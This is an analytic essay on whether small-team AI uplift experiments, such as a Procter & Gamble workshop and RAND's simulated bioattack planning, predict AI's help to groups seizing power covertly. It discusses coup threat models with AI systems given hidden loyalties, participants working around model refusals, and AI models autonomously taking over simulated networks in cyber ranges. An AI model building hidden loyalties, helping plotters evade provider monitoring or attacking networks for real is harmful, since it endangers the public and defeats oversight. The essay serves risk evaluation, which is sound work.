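# Do AI uplift experiments with small teams hold up under opposition, secrecy and friction?

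## What uplift experiments with small teams measure

An uplift experiment measures how much access to an AI system changes the performance of a person or team. Researchers recruit participants, give some of them the AI under test (the AI arm), withhold it from the rest (the control arm), and set everyone the same work. The uplift is the AI arm's performance minus the control arm's, and it can be zero or negative.

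Governments and AI companies use these experiments because most other tests of AI compare one system with another and don't measure what a person could do with either. A language model (a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes replies to requests) may pass a biology exam and still be of no use to a novice who wants to do biology. Measuring what a person could do with AI matters most where that person might do harm. One harm under discussion is the seizure of power, in which a few people take control of a state using AI in place of the many helpers they would once have needed.

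Researchers can't run an experiment in which a small group uses AI to try to seize power. Instead, they run trials in which small teams do ordinary or simulated work safely and legally, usually among people who want them to succeed. A group trying to seize power would face people working to stop it. It would also have to hide from investigators, obtain and move physical things, and cope with events that made its plans obsolete. AI may help less under those conditions, or more, or about the same amount. To tell which, one first has to know what the experiments measure.

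### From random assignment to a score

Every team has two possible results on a task, one with AI and one without, and the uplift for that team is the gap between them. No researcher ever sees both, because a team that has done the work once cannot come to it fresh again. Random assignment gets round this. If chance alone decides who gets the AI, the two arms should on average differ in nothing else, and the difference between their mean scores estimates the average uplift:

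$$\text{uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Each $Y$ is the score for one piece of work. Three people who write a plan together produce only one score, so experiments with teams quickly become expensive and tend to be small.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The paper first appeared as a working paper with 776 participants. The figures here come from the journal version, which counts 826 participants and analyses 791 of them.

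Between May and July 2024 the researchers ran one-day online workshops for staff from the company's commercial and research departments. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial and one research employee, because very small mixed groups like this usually do the company's early product work. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit. People in the AI conditions used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, after an hour of training in how to prompt it. Each person or pair produced five ideas, chose one and wrote it up. Expert evaluators then rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from. On average, more than three evaluators read each proposal.

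The researchers expressed scores in standard deviations, a measure of spread, based on the scores of people who worked alone without AI. Compared with that group, pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The main finding is that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 puts the average individual with AI at roughly the 64th percentile of individuals without it.

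The effect of AI on pairs, which is less prominent but more relevant to teams, was about 0.15 standard deviations (0.39 less 0.24), with a p-value of 0.24. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI in fact made no difference, and researchers commonly ask for less than 0.05. So the experiment is good evidence of uplift for individuals but only weak evidence of uplift for teams. AI may also have weakened participants' judgement. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent in the AI conditions. Among several possible reasons, the researchers suggest that AI tends to affirm an idea where a colleague would object.

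The workshop didn't test how teams cope with the opposition, secrecy and friction of a covert operation. No one was assigned to make proposals fail. Participants hid nothing from the researchers, who recorded every prompt and transcribed the pairs' conversations. The best proposals went to business unit leaders, but nobody had to make the product.

### A simulated plot, with the models of 2023

RAND, an American research institute, used the same method to study biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had researchers play malicious groups planning such an attack. The experiment is now dated, since it tested language models available in the summer of 2023, but much of the later work followed its pattern.

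Its core was twelve cells of three people and four scenarios. In each scenario one cell had the internet only, one had the internet and a first language model, and one had the internet and a second. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours. At the end each cell handed in a written plan. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), then met for two days to argue over the highest and lowest ratings before giving final ones. The researchers combined the biological rating $B$ and the operational rating $O$ into a single viability score:

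$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

This is a geometric mean, which punishes lopsided plans. Ratings of 4 and 9 give 6.0, where an ordinary average would give 6.5.

Cells with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for cells without one. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so it could easily be chance. No plan reached the scale's satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack.

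The researchers estimated, however, that an experiment with only twelve cells could detect a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take ten times the sample. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large average effect, but it provides little evidence about a modest one. The chat logs also show that one of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet as a result. So the experiment measured a model together with its safeguards, used by people who had limited hours to get round them.

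Results from three extra cells suggest that who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had AI. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all fifteen. The other consisted of people very practised with language models, and its plan came first, with a score of 5.24. The researchers attributed that success to the cell's diligent reading of academic literature, not to the model. The score may also be too high relative to the others, because this plan skipped the formal adjudication, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Similarly, in the Procter & Gamble experiment, the four conditions by themselves accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in quality between proposals.

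The cells only planned, and Mouton and colleagues expected execution to be harder than planning. No police force or informant was looking for the cells. They had nothing to conceal, and typed into a chat interface whose logs the researchers later read. The only opposition was what the four security experts imagined when they judged whether a plan would work. This is a real gap, since Mouton and colleagues themselves cite earlier research according to which the need to avoid police detection severely hampers such groups. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this study and another from the same period were limited enough that readers should treat them as a guide to further research, not as conclusive.

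Later research has left most of this gap open. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, led by Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants had only a little scientific training. Some planned from scratch with AI, some planned without it, and some planned without it one day and revised with it the next, which separates AI's help in making a plan from its help in revising one. The study confirmed material uplift in one of the four domains, the radiological. But it too scored written plans, and it used a security specialist's estimate of the probability that the authorities would stop the plot at each phase instead of a live opponent. Research on execution has progressed further, and a later randomised trial had novices work in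 a wet laboratory.

### Ecological, external and construct validity

Critics often call an experiment unrealistic without saying how. The complaint can mean several things, which need different remedies.

Ecological validity is how closely an experiment's tasks, setting and pressures match those of the target operation, the real activity that the experiment is meant to shed light on. The Procter & Gamble researchers reasonably claim it for their design, because employees worked on their own unit's problems over the video-call software they use every day. But the claim holds only for early product development at a large company. The same workshop has almost no ecological validity for a covert operation, so an experiment's ecological validity can only be judged against a particular target.

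External validity is how far a measured effect holds for other people, settings, times and outcomes. RAND's result, for example, could be right about the summer of 2023 and wrong about every model since. A result can also have external validity without ecological validity. Most laboratory science depends on this, since an effect found in a thoroughly artificial laboratory sometimes holds everywhere.

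Construct validity is the extent to which a study measures what it claims to measure. At Procter & Gamble, individuals without AI wrote about 380 words on average, and individuals with AI wrote about 500 more. If some of the evaluators, who were rating quality, mistook length for thoroughness, then part of the 0.37 difference in their ratings reflects how much text AI produces. The problem is worse for attack plans, because the score stands for whether the plan would have worked, which nobody will ever check.

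People who run these experiments know about such problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues approached 53 practitioners and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. (An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, is an experiment with random assignment.) Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each in government, at an AI company and elsewhere; nearly all the institutions were American. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies concerned biology. Seven of the 16 aimed at least partly to find out how much AI could help someone intent on serious misuse.

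One interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, doubted whether its laboratory environments were realistic enough. If they were not, the interviewee asked, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a misuse study has to confine participants to a few pathways to be possible at all. Finding no uplift on one pathway therefore does not rule out uplift on the others. This weakens reassuring results in particular, because a real adversary can pick the pathway on which AI helps most.

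The interviewees also said that researchers cannot recruit malicious actors, so they recruit students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from an adversary's. Paskov and colleagues add that policy often depends on rare or adversarial behaviour, while a trial reports an average. Even when that average is near zero, a few very capable people may benefit greatly.

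A more realistic setting might reduce these problems, but it can also weaken the comparison between the two arms. The longer and more natural the setting, the more chances participants have to swap tips across arms, or for those in the control arm to use a chatbot secretly. The interviews don't show how large any of these distortions is or in which direction it biases the result, because they record the concerns of sixteen practitioners, only one of them from an AI company. Finding out whether realism would raise or lower measured uplift requires experiments that vary how realistic the setting is.

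### From "it helped this team" to "it would help a small group take power"

Written out in full, the step from an experiment to a claim about power needs six premises.

1. AI access caused the difference in scores between the two arms.
2. The scores measure how well the participants did the work, and not just how good the result looked on paper.
3. The effect holds for the people who would try to take power, with the AI that they would have at the time.
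4. The tasks in the experiment are among those that hold such an attempt back, so that doing them better makes success likelier.
5. The effect survives opponents, secrecy, physical work and changing conditions.
6. What survives is large enough to alter the outcome.

Therefore, AI would help a small group take power.

The first premise is a matter of internal validity, the second of construct validity and the third of external validity. Random assignment secures the first if the experiment is big enough and the arms stay separate. Even for that premise, the evidence is thinner than one might expect, since Procter & Gamble's pairs did not gain significantly and RAND's cells did not gain at all.

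The fourth gets less attention than it deserves. A group that writes excellent plans but has no one to carry them out gains nothing from writing better ones. The sixth is similar. If AI had added a whole point to the average RAND plan, its score would have risen from about 3.5 to about 4.5, which on that scale is still a plan with multiple flaws. But a much smaller gain could be decisive for a group that was already close.

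The fifth premise, which is needed to apply results from calm experiments to contested undertakings, is that the effect of AI stays the same when conditions change. It fails only if there is an interaction between AI and the conditions. Opposition could make everything harder without causing the premise to fail, since it makes things harder for people without AI as well. The comforting inference, that AI would not help real conspirators because it did not help RAND's cells, depends on the same premise.

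### Help with the work, or doing without the helpers

The main argument for expecting AI to matter to small groups in particular is theoretical rather than experimental. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people might use AI to seize a state. It starts from the observation that even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do all this work would remove the need to win them over. The paper describes several routes. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others then deploy, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

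The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can do physical work through robots. In April 2025 the three considered such AI well beyond the systems of the day, though plausibly achievable within five or ten years. So a measured uplift for GPT-4 neither supports nor undermines the argument.

Uplift experiments give people AI, whereas in Forethought's scenarios AI replaces people. The closest thing to a test of replacement is the Procter & Gamble finding that one person with AI matched a pair without it. AI replaced the second person there only in the sense of supplying a colleague's knowledge and ideas. A soldier matters in a coup because he can refuse or tell someone, and scoring the quality of proposals doesn't show whether AI could make his consent unnecessary. The experiments may also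 miss a benefit of replacing people, since Forethought points out that weapons development by AI would need no human workers who might blow the whistle, and an experiment in which nobody has a secret to keep can't measure that advantage.

### Three different small groups

How much the absence of opposition, secrecy and friction matters depends on who the small group is. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluations of AI misuse routinely leave this implicit. Zhang proposes that researchers state six attributes of the actor in advance: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. The obstacles an actor faces vary just as much as these attributes, as a rough comparison shows.

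| Actor | Who opposes them | What they must hide | Physical means they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company insider, such as the head of a leading AI project | Colleagues, security staff, auditors, the board, government overseers | The purpose of the work, and any tampering with AI systems | Few at first, since the computers are already there; armed force, or control of someone else's, at the end |
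| An official with lawful authority, such as a head of state or a general | Courts, legislators, rival commanders, subordinates who refuse, the public | Mainly the intention, since many of the orders look lawful | Already under their command, so long as people or machines obey |
| An outside group | Police, intelligence services, informants, the AI provider's own monitoring | Nearly everything, including that the group exists | Premises, materials, equipment and transport, all to be got from scratch |

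Forethought expects the greatest danger from the actors in the first two rows, but the misuse experiments fall almost entirely in the third. RAND's four scenarios featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a regional terrorist faction and a private military company, and the Amazon-led study cast its non-experts as plotters with a history of radicalisation. The actors who worry Forethought most have working conditions closer to those of Procter & Gamble's employees, who had lawful access to their employer's systems and colleagues nearby.

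The measured uplift therefore can't be discounted for realism by the same amount in all three cases. Secrecy and supply problems may cancel most of the advantage AI gives an outside group but hardly affect an official. The official's difficulty is that a colonel may refuse to carry out an order, and neither experiment included anyone in the colonel's position.

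## When hard conditions change uplift and when they only make the task harder

Opposition can make a task harder without changing the uplift. Suppose teams without AI average 5 out of 10 on a task and teams with AI average 6. If an opponent lowers every team's score by two points, the averages fall to 3 and 4, and the uplift is still one point. An experiment without the opponent would overestimate how well both groups do under opposition, but it would measure the uplift correctly.

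The result of a calm experiment stops carrying over when opposition lowers one arm's scores more than the other's. Suppose AI adds one point in calm conditions. If an opponent takes two points from teams without AI and three from teams with it, the uplift disappears. If the losses are three points without AI and one with it, the uplift triples. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of AI depends on another condition, such as the presence of an opponent. A critic of calm experiments therefore has to show an interaction, not just that real operations are difficult. Whether there is an interaction depends partly on how one measures uplift.

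### Differences and ratios

When the outcome is success or failure, there are two common ways to express uplift. One is the difference between the two arms' chances of success, and the other is the ratio of those chances:

$$\text{difference} = p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{control}} \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{control}}}$$

AI that has no effect gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

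Relative and absolute measures of an effect can lead to different conclusions from the same data. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from trials of drugs that lower blood pressure. The drugs cut the risk of a stroke within five years to 0.6 times what it would have been, both for patients whose initial risk was fairly high (about 200 in 1,000) and for those whose initial risk was low (15 in 1,000). But they prevented about 80 strokes per 1,000 patients in the high-risk group and about 6 per 1,000 in the low-risk group, a thirteenfold difference.

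On the difference scale, an interaction is a difference of differences. One takes the uplift under opposition and subtracts the uplift in calm conditions:

$$\text{interaction} = (p_{\text{AI, opposed}} - p_{\text{control, opposed}}) - (p_{\text{AI, calm}} - p_{\text{control, calm}})$$

Zero means that opposition does not change the difference. On the ratio scale, the interaction is the opposed ratio divided by the calm ratio, and 1 means no interaction.

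An interaction can be positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol show this in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) with old data on lung cancer. Among people never exposed to asbestos, the risk was 0.0011 for non-smokers and 0.0095 for smokers. Among people exposed to it, the risks were 0.0067 and 0.0450. Smoking added 0.0084 to the risk without asbestos and 0.0383 with it, a positive additive interaction of about 0.03. But smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 without asbestos and by only 6.7 with it, a negative multiplicative interaction.

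They also report that if two factors both affect an outcome, the factors must interact on at least one of the two scales. So if AI and opposition both affect a group's chances, opposition must change the uplift on at least one scale. The premise that the effect of AI survives opposition is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the scale.

VanderWeele and Knol favour the difference for most policy purposes because it shows how many cases are affected. In one of their illustrations, a drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 per cent in one group of patients and from 4 to 10 per cent in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Similarly, a government that wants to know how many more plots would succeed because of AI needs to multiply the difference in success rates by the number of plots. The ratio is useful because under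 some conditions it carries over from one setting to another. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, advises researchers to name their scale before they estimate anything. This seems especially wise for uplift, where an AI company and its critics could each pick the scale that suits them.

### An undertaking with ten stages

An example with invented numbers shows what different kinds of hardship do. An undertaking has ten stages, and all ten must succeed. Without AI a group passes each stage with probability 0.80, and with AI it passes each with probability 0.90. Its overall chances are then

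$$0.80^{10} \approx 0.107 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.90^{10} \approx 0.349$$

AI multiplies the chance of passing any one stage by only 1.125, but it multiplies the chance of passing all ten by 3.25, an absolute increase of 0.24.

The table changes one condition at a time. The ratios come from the unrounded probabilities.

| Condition (all numbers invented) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
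|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm setting | 0.107 | 0.349 | 0.24 | 3.25 |
| Friction multiplies every stage's chance by 0.9 in both arms | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.08 | 3.25 |
| AI helps at only five of the ten stages | 0.107 | 0.193 | 0.09 | 1.80 |
| Using AI adds a 5 per cent risk of exposure at every stage | 0.107 | 0.209 | 0.10 | 1.94 |
| AI cuts the group from 20 people to 4, each with a 2 per cent chance of leaking | 0.072 | 0.322 | 0.25 | 4.49 |

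Friction, the accumulated delays and breakdowns that separate a plan from its execution, makes the task harder for both arms here. The factor of 0.9 appears in both probabilities and cancels in their ratio, which stays the same. But the difference between them falls by about two thirds. Among 100 groups, AI would produce 24 extra successes in calm conditions and 8 under friction.

The ratio stays the same only because friction in the example removes the same share of successes from each arm. If friction instead subtracted 0.08 from the chance of success at every stage, those chances would be 0.72 and 0.82 in the two arms, and the ratio would rise to 3.67. Colnet and colleagues make a related point with a model based on Russian roulette, in which playing adds a fixed chance of death to a person's existing risks. The ratio of players' survival to non-players' survival is therefore the same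 for everyone, while the difference depends on how likely they were to survive without playing. Which measure stays constant depends on how the harm works, and one has to learn that from something other than the data.

If AI helps at only five of the ten stages, the difference is 0.09, almost the same as under friction. The two cases call for different forecasts, because the difference would rise back towards 0.24 if the friction eased but would stay at 0.09 if AI still helped at only five stages. Reporting the ratio as well as the difference distinguishes the two cases, since the ratio is 3.25 under friction and 1.80 when AI helps at five stages.

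Exposure is a risk only for the AI arm. For instance, an AI provider might notice what a group is asking about and tell the police. If exposure ends the attempt, each stage with AI succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the ratio drops to 1.94. The ratio can also drop below 1. If the group uses AI at all ten stages, with the same exposure risk, but AI helps at only four of them, its overall chance of success is 0.103, slightly worse than the 0.107 it would have had without AI. VanderWeele and Knol call such a reversal a qualitative or crossover interaction. The group could still come out ahead, with a ratio of 1.30, by using AI only at the four stages where it helps, but it would need to know which stages those were.

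Leaks have the opposite effect. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, a group of 20 keeps its secret with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and a group of 4 with probability 0.92. The smaller group benefits from this lower risk of leaks as well as from AI's help with the work, so the ratio rises to 4.49. The difference rises only from 0.24 to 0.25, because leaks also slightly lower the chances of the group with AI. This case assumes that AI can do the work of the sixteen missing people, which no uplift experiment has tested, and that larger groups are more likely to leak, for which there is separate evidence.

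### Floors, ceilings and stages that fail together

A task can be so hard that an experiment can't detect uplift. If bad conditions halve the chance of success at every stage, the overall chance is about 1 in 9,500 without AI and 1 in 2,900 with it. The ratio is still 3.25, but an experiment with 100 teams in each arm would almost certainly record no successes. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Because of it, a null result on a very hard task is weak evidence that AI wouldn't help, and researchers who make a task more realistic by making it harder may be unable to detect the effect they wanted to measure.

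A ceiling effect causes the same problem when the task is easy. Suppose each stage has a 0.98 chance of success without AI. The overall chance is already 0.82, so no AI could achieve a ratio above 1.22. In the calm setting, AI halved the chance of failing each stage from 0.20 to 0.10, which gave a ratio of 3.25. If it also halves the chance here, from 0.02 to 0.01, the ratio is only 1.11. It would be a mistake to apply either ratio to the other task, even though AI halves the chance of failing each stage in both.

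Multiplying the ten probabilities also assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that groups that pass one stage are no more likely than others to pass the rest. In practice, a capable group tends to do well at all of them. In the extreme case, one underlying factor decides all ten stages, so the overall chances are 0.80 and 0.90, and the ratio is 1.125.

In a less extreme case, half of all groups are strong and pass each stage with probability 0.95, while the other half are weak and pass with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.80. AI again halves each group's chance of failing a stage, so the average with AI is still 0.90. The chance of overall success now rises from 0.31 to 0.46, a ratio of 1.51, compared with 3.25 in the independent calculation. Multiplying together the average uplift measured at each stage therefore exaggerates the overall ratio if groups differ a lot in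 ability.

AI also helps the two kinds of group differently, raising the strong groups' chance of success from 0.60 to 0.78 and the weak groups' from 0.01 to 0.15. The weak groups gain far more in relative terms (a ratio of about 11, against 1.3), but the strong groups gain more successes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) expects a similar pattern in reality. States and groups with equivalent resources may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced equipment. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. The example supports this, because the pooled ratio of 1.51 matches neither group's ratio.

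### What has to be the same in both settings

Discussions of external validity usually list threats, or reasons a result may not hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead wanted a list of the assumptions that would justify applying a result in a new setting. They think researchers avoid writing such assumptions down because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions", since an explicit assumption invites attack.

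Their method starts with a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The researcher marks every place where the mechanism might differ between the experiment and the target. By leaving a place unmarked, the researcher claims that the mechanism there is the same in both. If every place is marked, nothing carries over from the experiment to the target, because they have no known mechanism in common. If some places are unmarked, formal rules determine whether one can calculate the effect in the target from the experiment and whatever one can observe in the target.

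Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at any given age in both cities, one can take the Los Angeles results age by age and weight them by New York's ages:

$$P^*(\text{outcome} \mid \text{treatment}) = \sum_{z} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{treatment}, z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $z$ is the age group, and the star marks quantities for New York. The same sum would work for the strong and weak groups. If the experiment had equal numbers of each but nine in ten of the real groups were strong, the reweighted chances would be 0.54 without AI and 0.71 with it, a ratio of 1.32.

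Their next example shows why data alone can't justify this. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill correlates with age but doesn't affect the outcome. If the two cities differ in language skill because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting, but not if New Yorkers are the same age and learn the language earlier. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so someone has to know why the cities differ.

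When other people resist an undertaking, the link between doing the work well and succeeding may differ between the experiment and the real setting, because opponents act on that link. Reweighting the results by skill or experience can't correct for this. Researchers could fill the gap with observations from the real setting, but they would need records of real attempts with and without AI. Failed conspirators don't reliably leave records, and the groups that chose to use AI would probably differ from the others in other ways too.

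Experiments that score written plans have another problem, which is that a plan's rating is a stand-in for its success. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss trials that measure a stand-in, such as cholesterol, instead of the disease itself. The result may still be useful in a new population if the stand-in predicts the disease there as it did in the trial. Nobody has measured how well plan ratings predict success in even one setting.

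Pearl and Bareinboim describe their rules as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might change the effect of any other. A researcher who can defend the claim that certain factors don't interact may therefore apply more of a result to a new setting than the rules allow. In the friction case, the ratio stayed the same because we assumed that friction reduced both arms' results by the same proportion. That assumption might be wrong, but it is specific enough to test. Measuring each stage separately would also help, because researchers could then replace a doubtful estimate for one stage and keep the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*,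 ask researchers to state which people, tasks and settings a result applies to, and name short artificial tasks among the threats to applying it more widely.

### Reasons to think experiments overstate uplift

Those who think experiments overstate AI uplift usually argue that the experiments leave out resistance and execution, where AI is least useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this argument about lone actors, saying that they mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but are still limited by their own expertise and by physical work.

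The ten-stage example supports only part of this. In an experiment that covered just the five stages where AI helps, the chance of success would be 0.33 without AI and 0.59 with it, a difference of 0.26 and a ratio of 1.80. Over all ten stages, including the five where AI doesn't help, the difference is 0.09 and the ratio is still 1.80. Leaving out those five stages therefore makes the difference look about three times as large but doesn't change the ratio. The ratio would be wrong only if someone assumed that AI helps just as much at the untested stages, and so predicted 3.25.

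Resistance works like friction: if opponents hamper everyone equally, the difference between teams with and without AI shrinks, but the ratio stays the same. Experiments overstate the ratio as well only if opponents hurt AI users more. That could happen, for example, because using AI exposes them, or because defenders' own AI cancels the attackers' gains. Either may be true, but the lack of opponents in experiments doesn't establish either.

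*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that AI company employees who serve as participants may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people who pose a threat. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most laboratory studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems.

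Whether able participants inflate the result depends on what they are good at. If they are good at the work, they resemble the strong groups, who showed a larger difference than the weak groups but a much smaller ratio. An experiment on them would therefore overstate the difference for weaker plotters and understate the ratio. If they are good at using AI in particular, the experiment would overstate both. Suppose the same tool raised real plotters' chance of success at each stage from 0.80 to only 0.85. The difference in their overall chance of success would be 0.09 and the ratio 1.83, both well below what the experiment found.

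### Reasons to think experiments understate uplift

People who expect experiments to understate uplift point out that real actors have more time, stronger motives, more practice with AI, better tools and newer models than participants do. Some of these advantages would also help a group without AI, so they don't all affect uplift in the same way.

Time is the clearest case. RAND's participants could spend at most 80 hours each, while a real group might have years. We can represent the extra time as a second try at any stage that fails. The chance of passing a stage then rises from 0.80 to 0.96 without AI and from 0.90 to 0.99 with it, which makes the overall chances 0.66 and 0.90. The difference between them is still 0.24, but the ratio falls from 3.25 to 1.36. An experiment with too little time would therefore get the difference about right but greatly overstate the ratio. Extra time supports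 the claim that experiments understate uplift only if people with AI use it better than people without, or if the time limit was so tight that almost no one in either arm could succeed.

Much the same goes for motivation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests paying participants in a way that imitates the motivation a malicious actor might have. That would make the setting more realistic, but a determined person without AI also reads more and gives up less easily. AI could conceivably make up for part of a lack of effort, in which case half-hearted participants would show more uplift than committed ones.

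Practice with AI is a stronger argument because it improves results only in the AI arm. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. In the example, if practice raises the chance per stage with AI from 0.90 to 0.95, the difference doubles to 0.49 and the ratio rises to 5.58. Better tools and newer models have the same effect. Another interviewee complained that people often confuse how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would do in the few years after a model's launch, as they got better at using AI. Experiments measure current performance, although safety decisions usually require an estimate of that later performance.

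Newer models complicate the comparison, though. Paskov and colleagues report that AI is spreading into everyday tools, which makes it harder to define working without it. If the realistic alternative to the new model is an older one that gives 0.85 per stage, the new model's 0.95 yields a ratio of 3.04, not 5.58. The 5.58 figure is right for measuring AI's total effect on what small groups can do, while 3.04 is right for a company deciding whether to release its next model.

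Control participants who secretly use AI can also hide uplift. One interviewee expected more of this cheating in these studies than in drug trials, because a control participant can open a chatbot but probably can't obtain the trial drug. If a quarter of the control groups in the example secretly used AI and benefited as much as the treatment groups, the measured difference would fall from 0.24 to 0.18 and the ratio from 3.25 to 2.08.

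### Adding the errors together

If the stages are independent, the corrections to the uplift ratio multiply. Suppose the calm experiment gives a ratio of 3.25, but under hard conditions AI helps at only five stages and exposure reduces AI users' chance of success by 5 per cent at every stage. Suppose also that AI cuts the group from 20 people to 4, with a 2 per cent chance of a leak from each person, and that practised users reach a 0.95 chance of success at the stages where AI helps. The ratio is then 1.95, so the calm experiment overstated it considerably. If the chance of a leak is 5 per cent per person instead, the ratio is 3.21, and the calm experiment was almost exactly right, but only because its errors happened to cancel.

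With a slightly higher leak rate, the experiment would have understated the ratio. Neither side can therefore show whether an experiment overstates or understates uplift by counting what it leaves out. They would need to estimate a few specific quantities, such as how likely AI use is to expose a group and how likely each additional member is to talk. Those quantities vary between actors, and a head of state whose orders look lawful may have little to fear from exposure or leaks. Without the corrections for exposure and leaks, the same assumptions give a ratio of 2.36, and the most important factor is the number of stages at which AI helps, including any stage at which a subordinate can refuse.

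## Opponents who respond

The ten-stage example treated opposition as a fixed handicap, like a locked door. But a guard may hear a noise, call for help and watch that entrance more closely the next night. The difficulty a guard adds therefore depends on what the intruders do, and may depend on whether they have AI.

A simple formula that economists use for contests shows why this matters. If $a$ is the attacker's strength and $d$ is the defender's, the attacker's chance of success is

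$$p = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

When the two sides are equally strong, the attacker's chance of success is 0.50. If AI doubles only the attacker's strength, the chance rises to 0.67. If AI doubles both sides' strength, it stays at 0.50. An experiment in a static setting, meaning one that changes only when the participant acts, measures only $a$. It might correctly show that AI doubles a group's strength, but it wouldn't show whether the group's chance of success is 0.67 or 0.50.

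The table takes a group with a strength of 1 without AI and 2 with it, and varies the opponent.

| Opponent's strength (all numbers invented) | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against everyone | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 2 against everyone | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 9 against everyone | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.82 |
| 1 against groups without AI, 1.5 against groups with it | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
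| 1 against groups without AI, 2 against groups with it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A strong opponent doesn't necessarily reduce uplift. Doubling the opponent's strength against everyone leaves the difference at 0.17 and raises the ratio. Against an opponent with a strength of 9, AI still nearly doubles the group's chance of success, although the group will probably fail either way. The difference and the ratio both fall only when the opponent is stronger against groups that have AI, as in the last two rows.

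Uplift also depends on the comparison being made. Suppose police forces everywhere adopt AI and double their strength, whether or not a particular group uses it. A group with AI then has a 0.50 chance of success, the same as before anyone had AI, while a group without AI has a 0.33 chance. AI therefore gives any one group an uplift of 0.17, which is what an experiment would measure if both arms faced the same AI-equipped opponent. The increase in successful plots since AI appeared is a different quantity, and in this example it is zero.

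The formula reduces each side to one number, so it can't represent an opponent who moves forces to wherever the attack is. Evidence about how opponents respond has to come from actual contests. Most of the recent evidence involving AI comes from computer security, where researchers can build a network, have an AI system attack it and record everything.

### Networks that nobody defended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attack and defence. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network that the attacker has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours.

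In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

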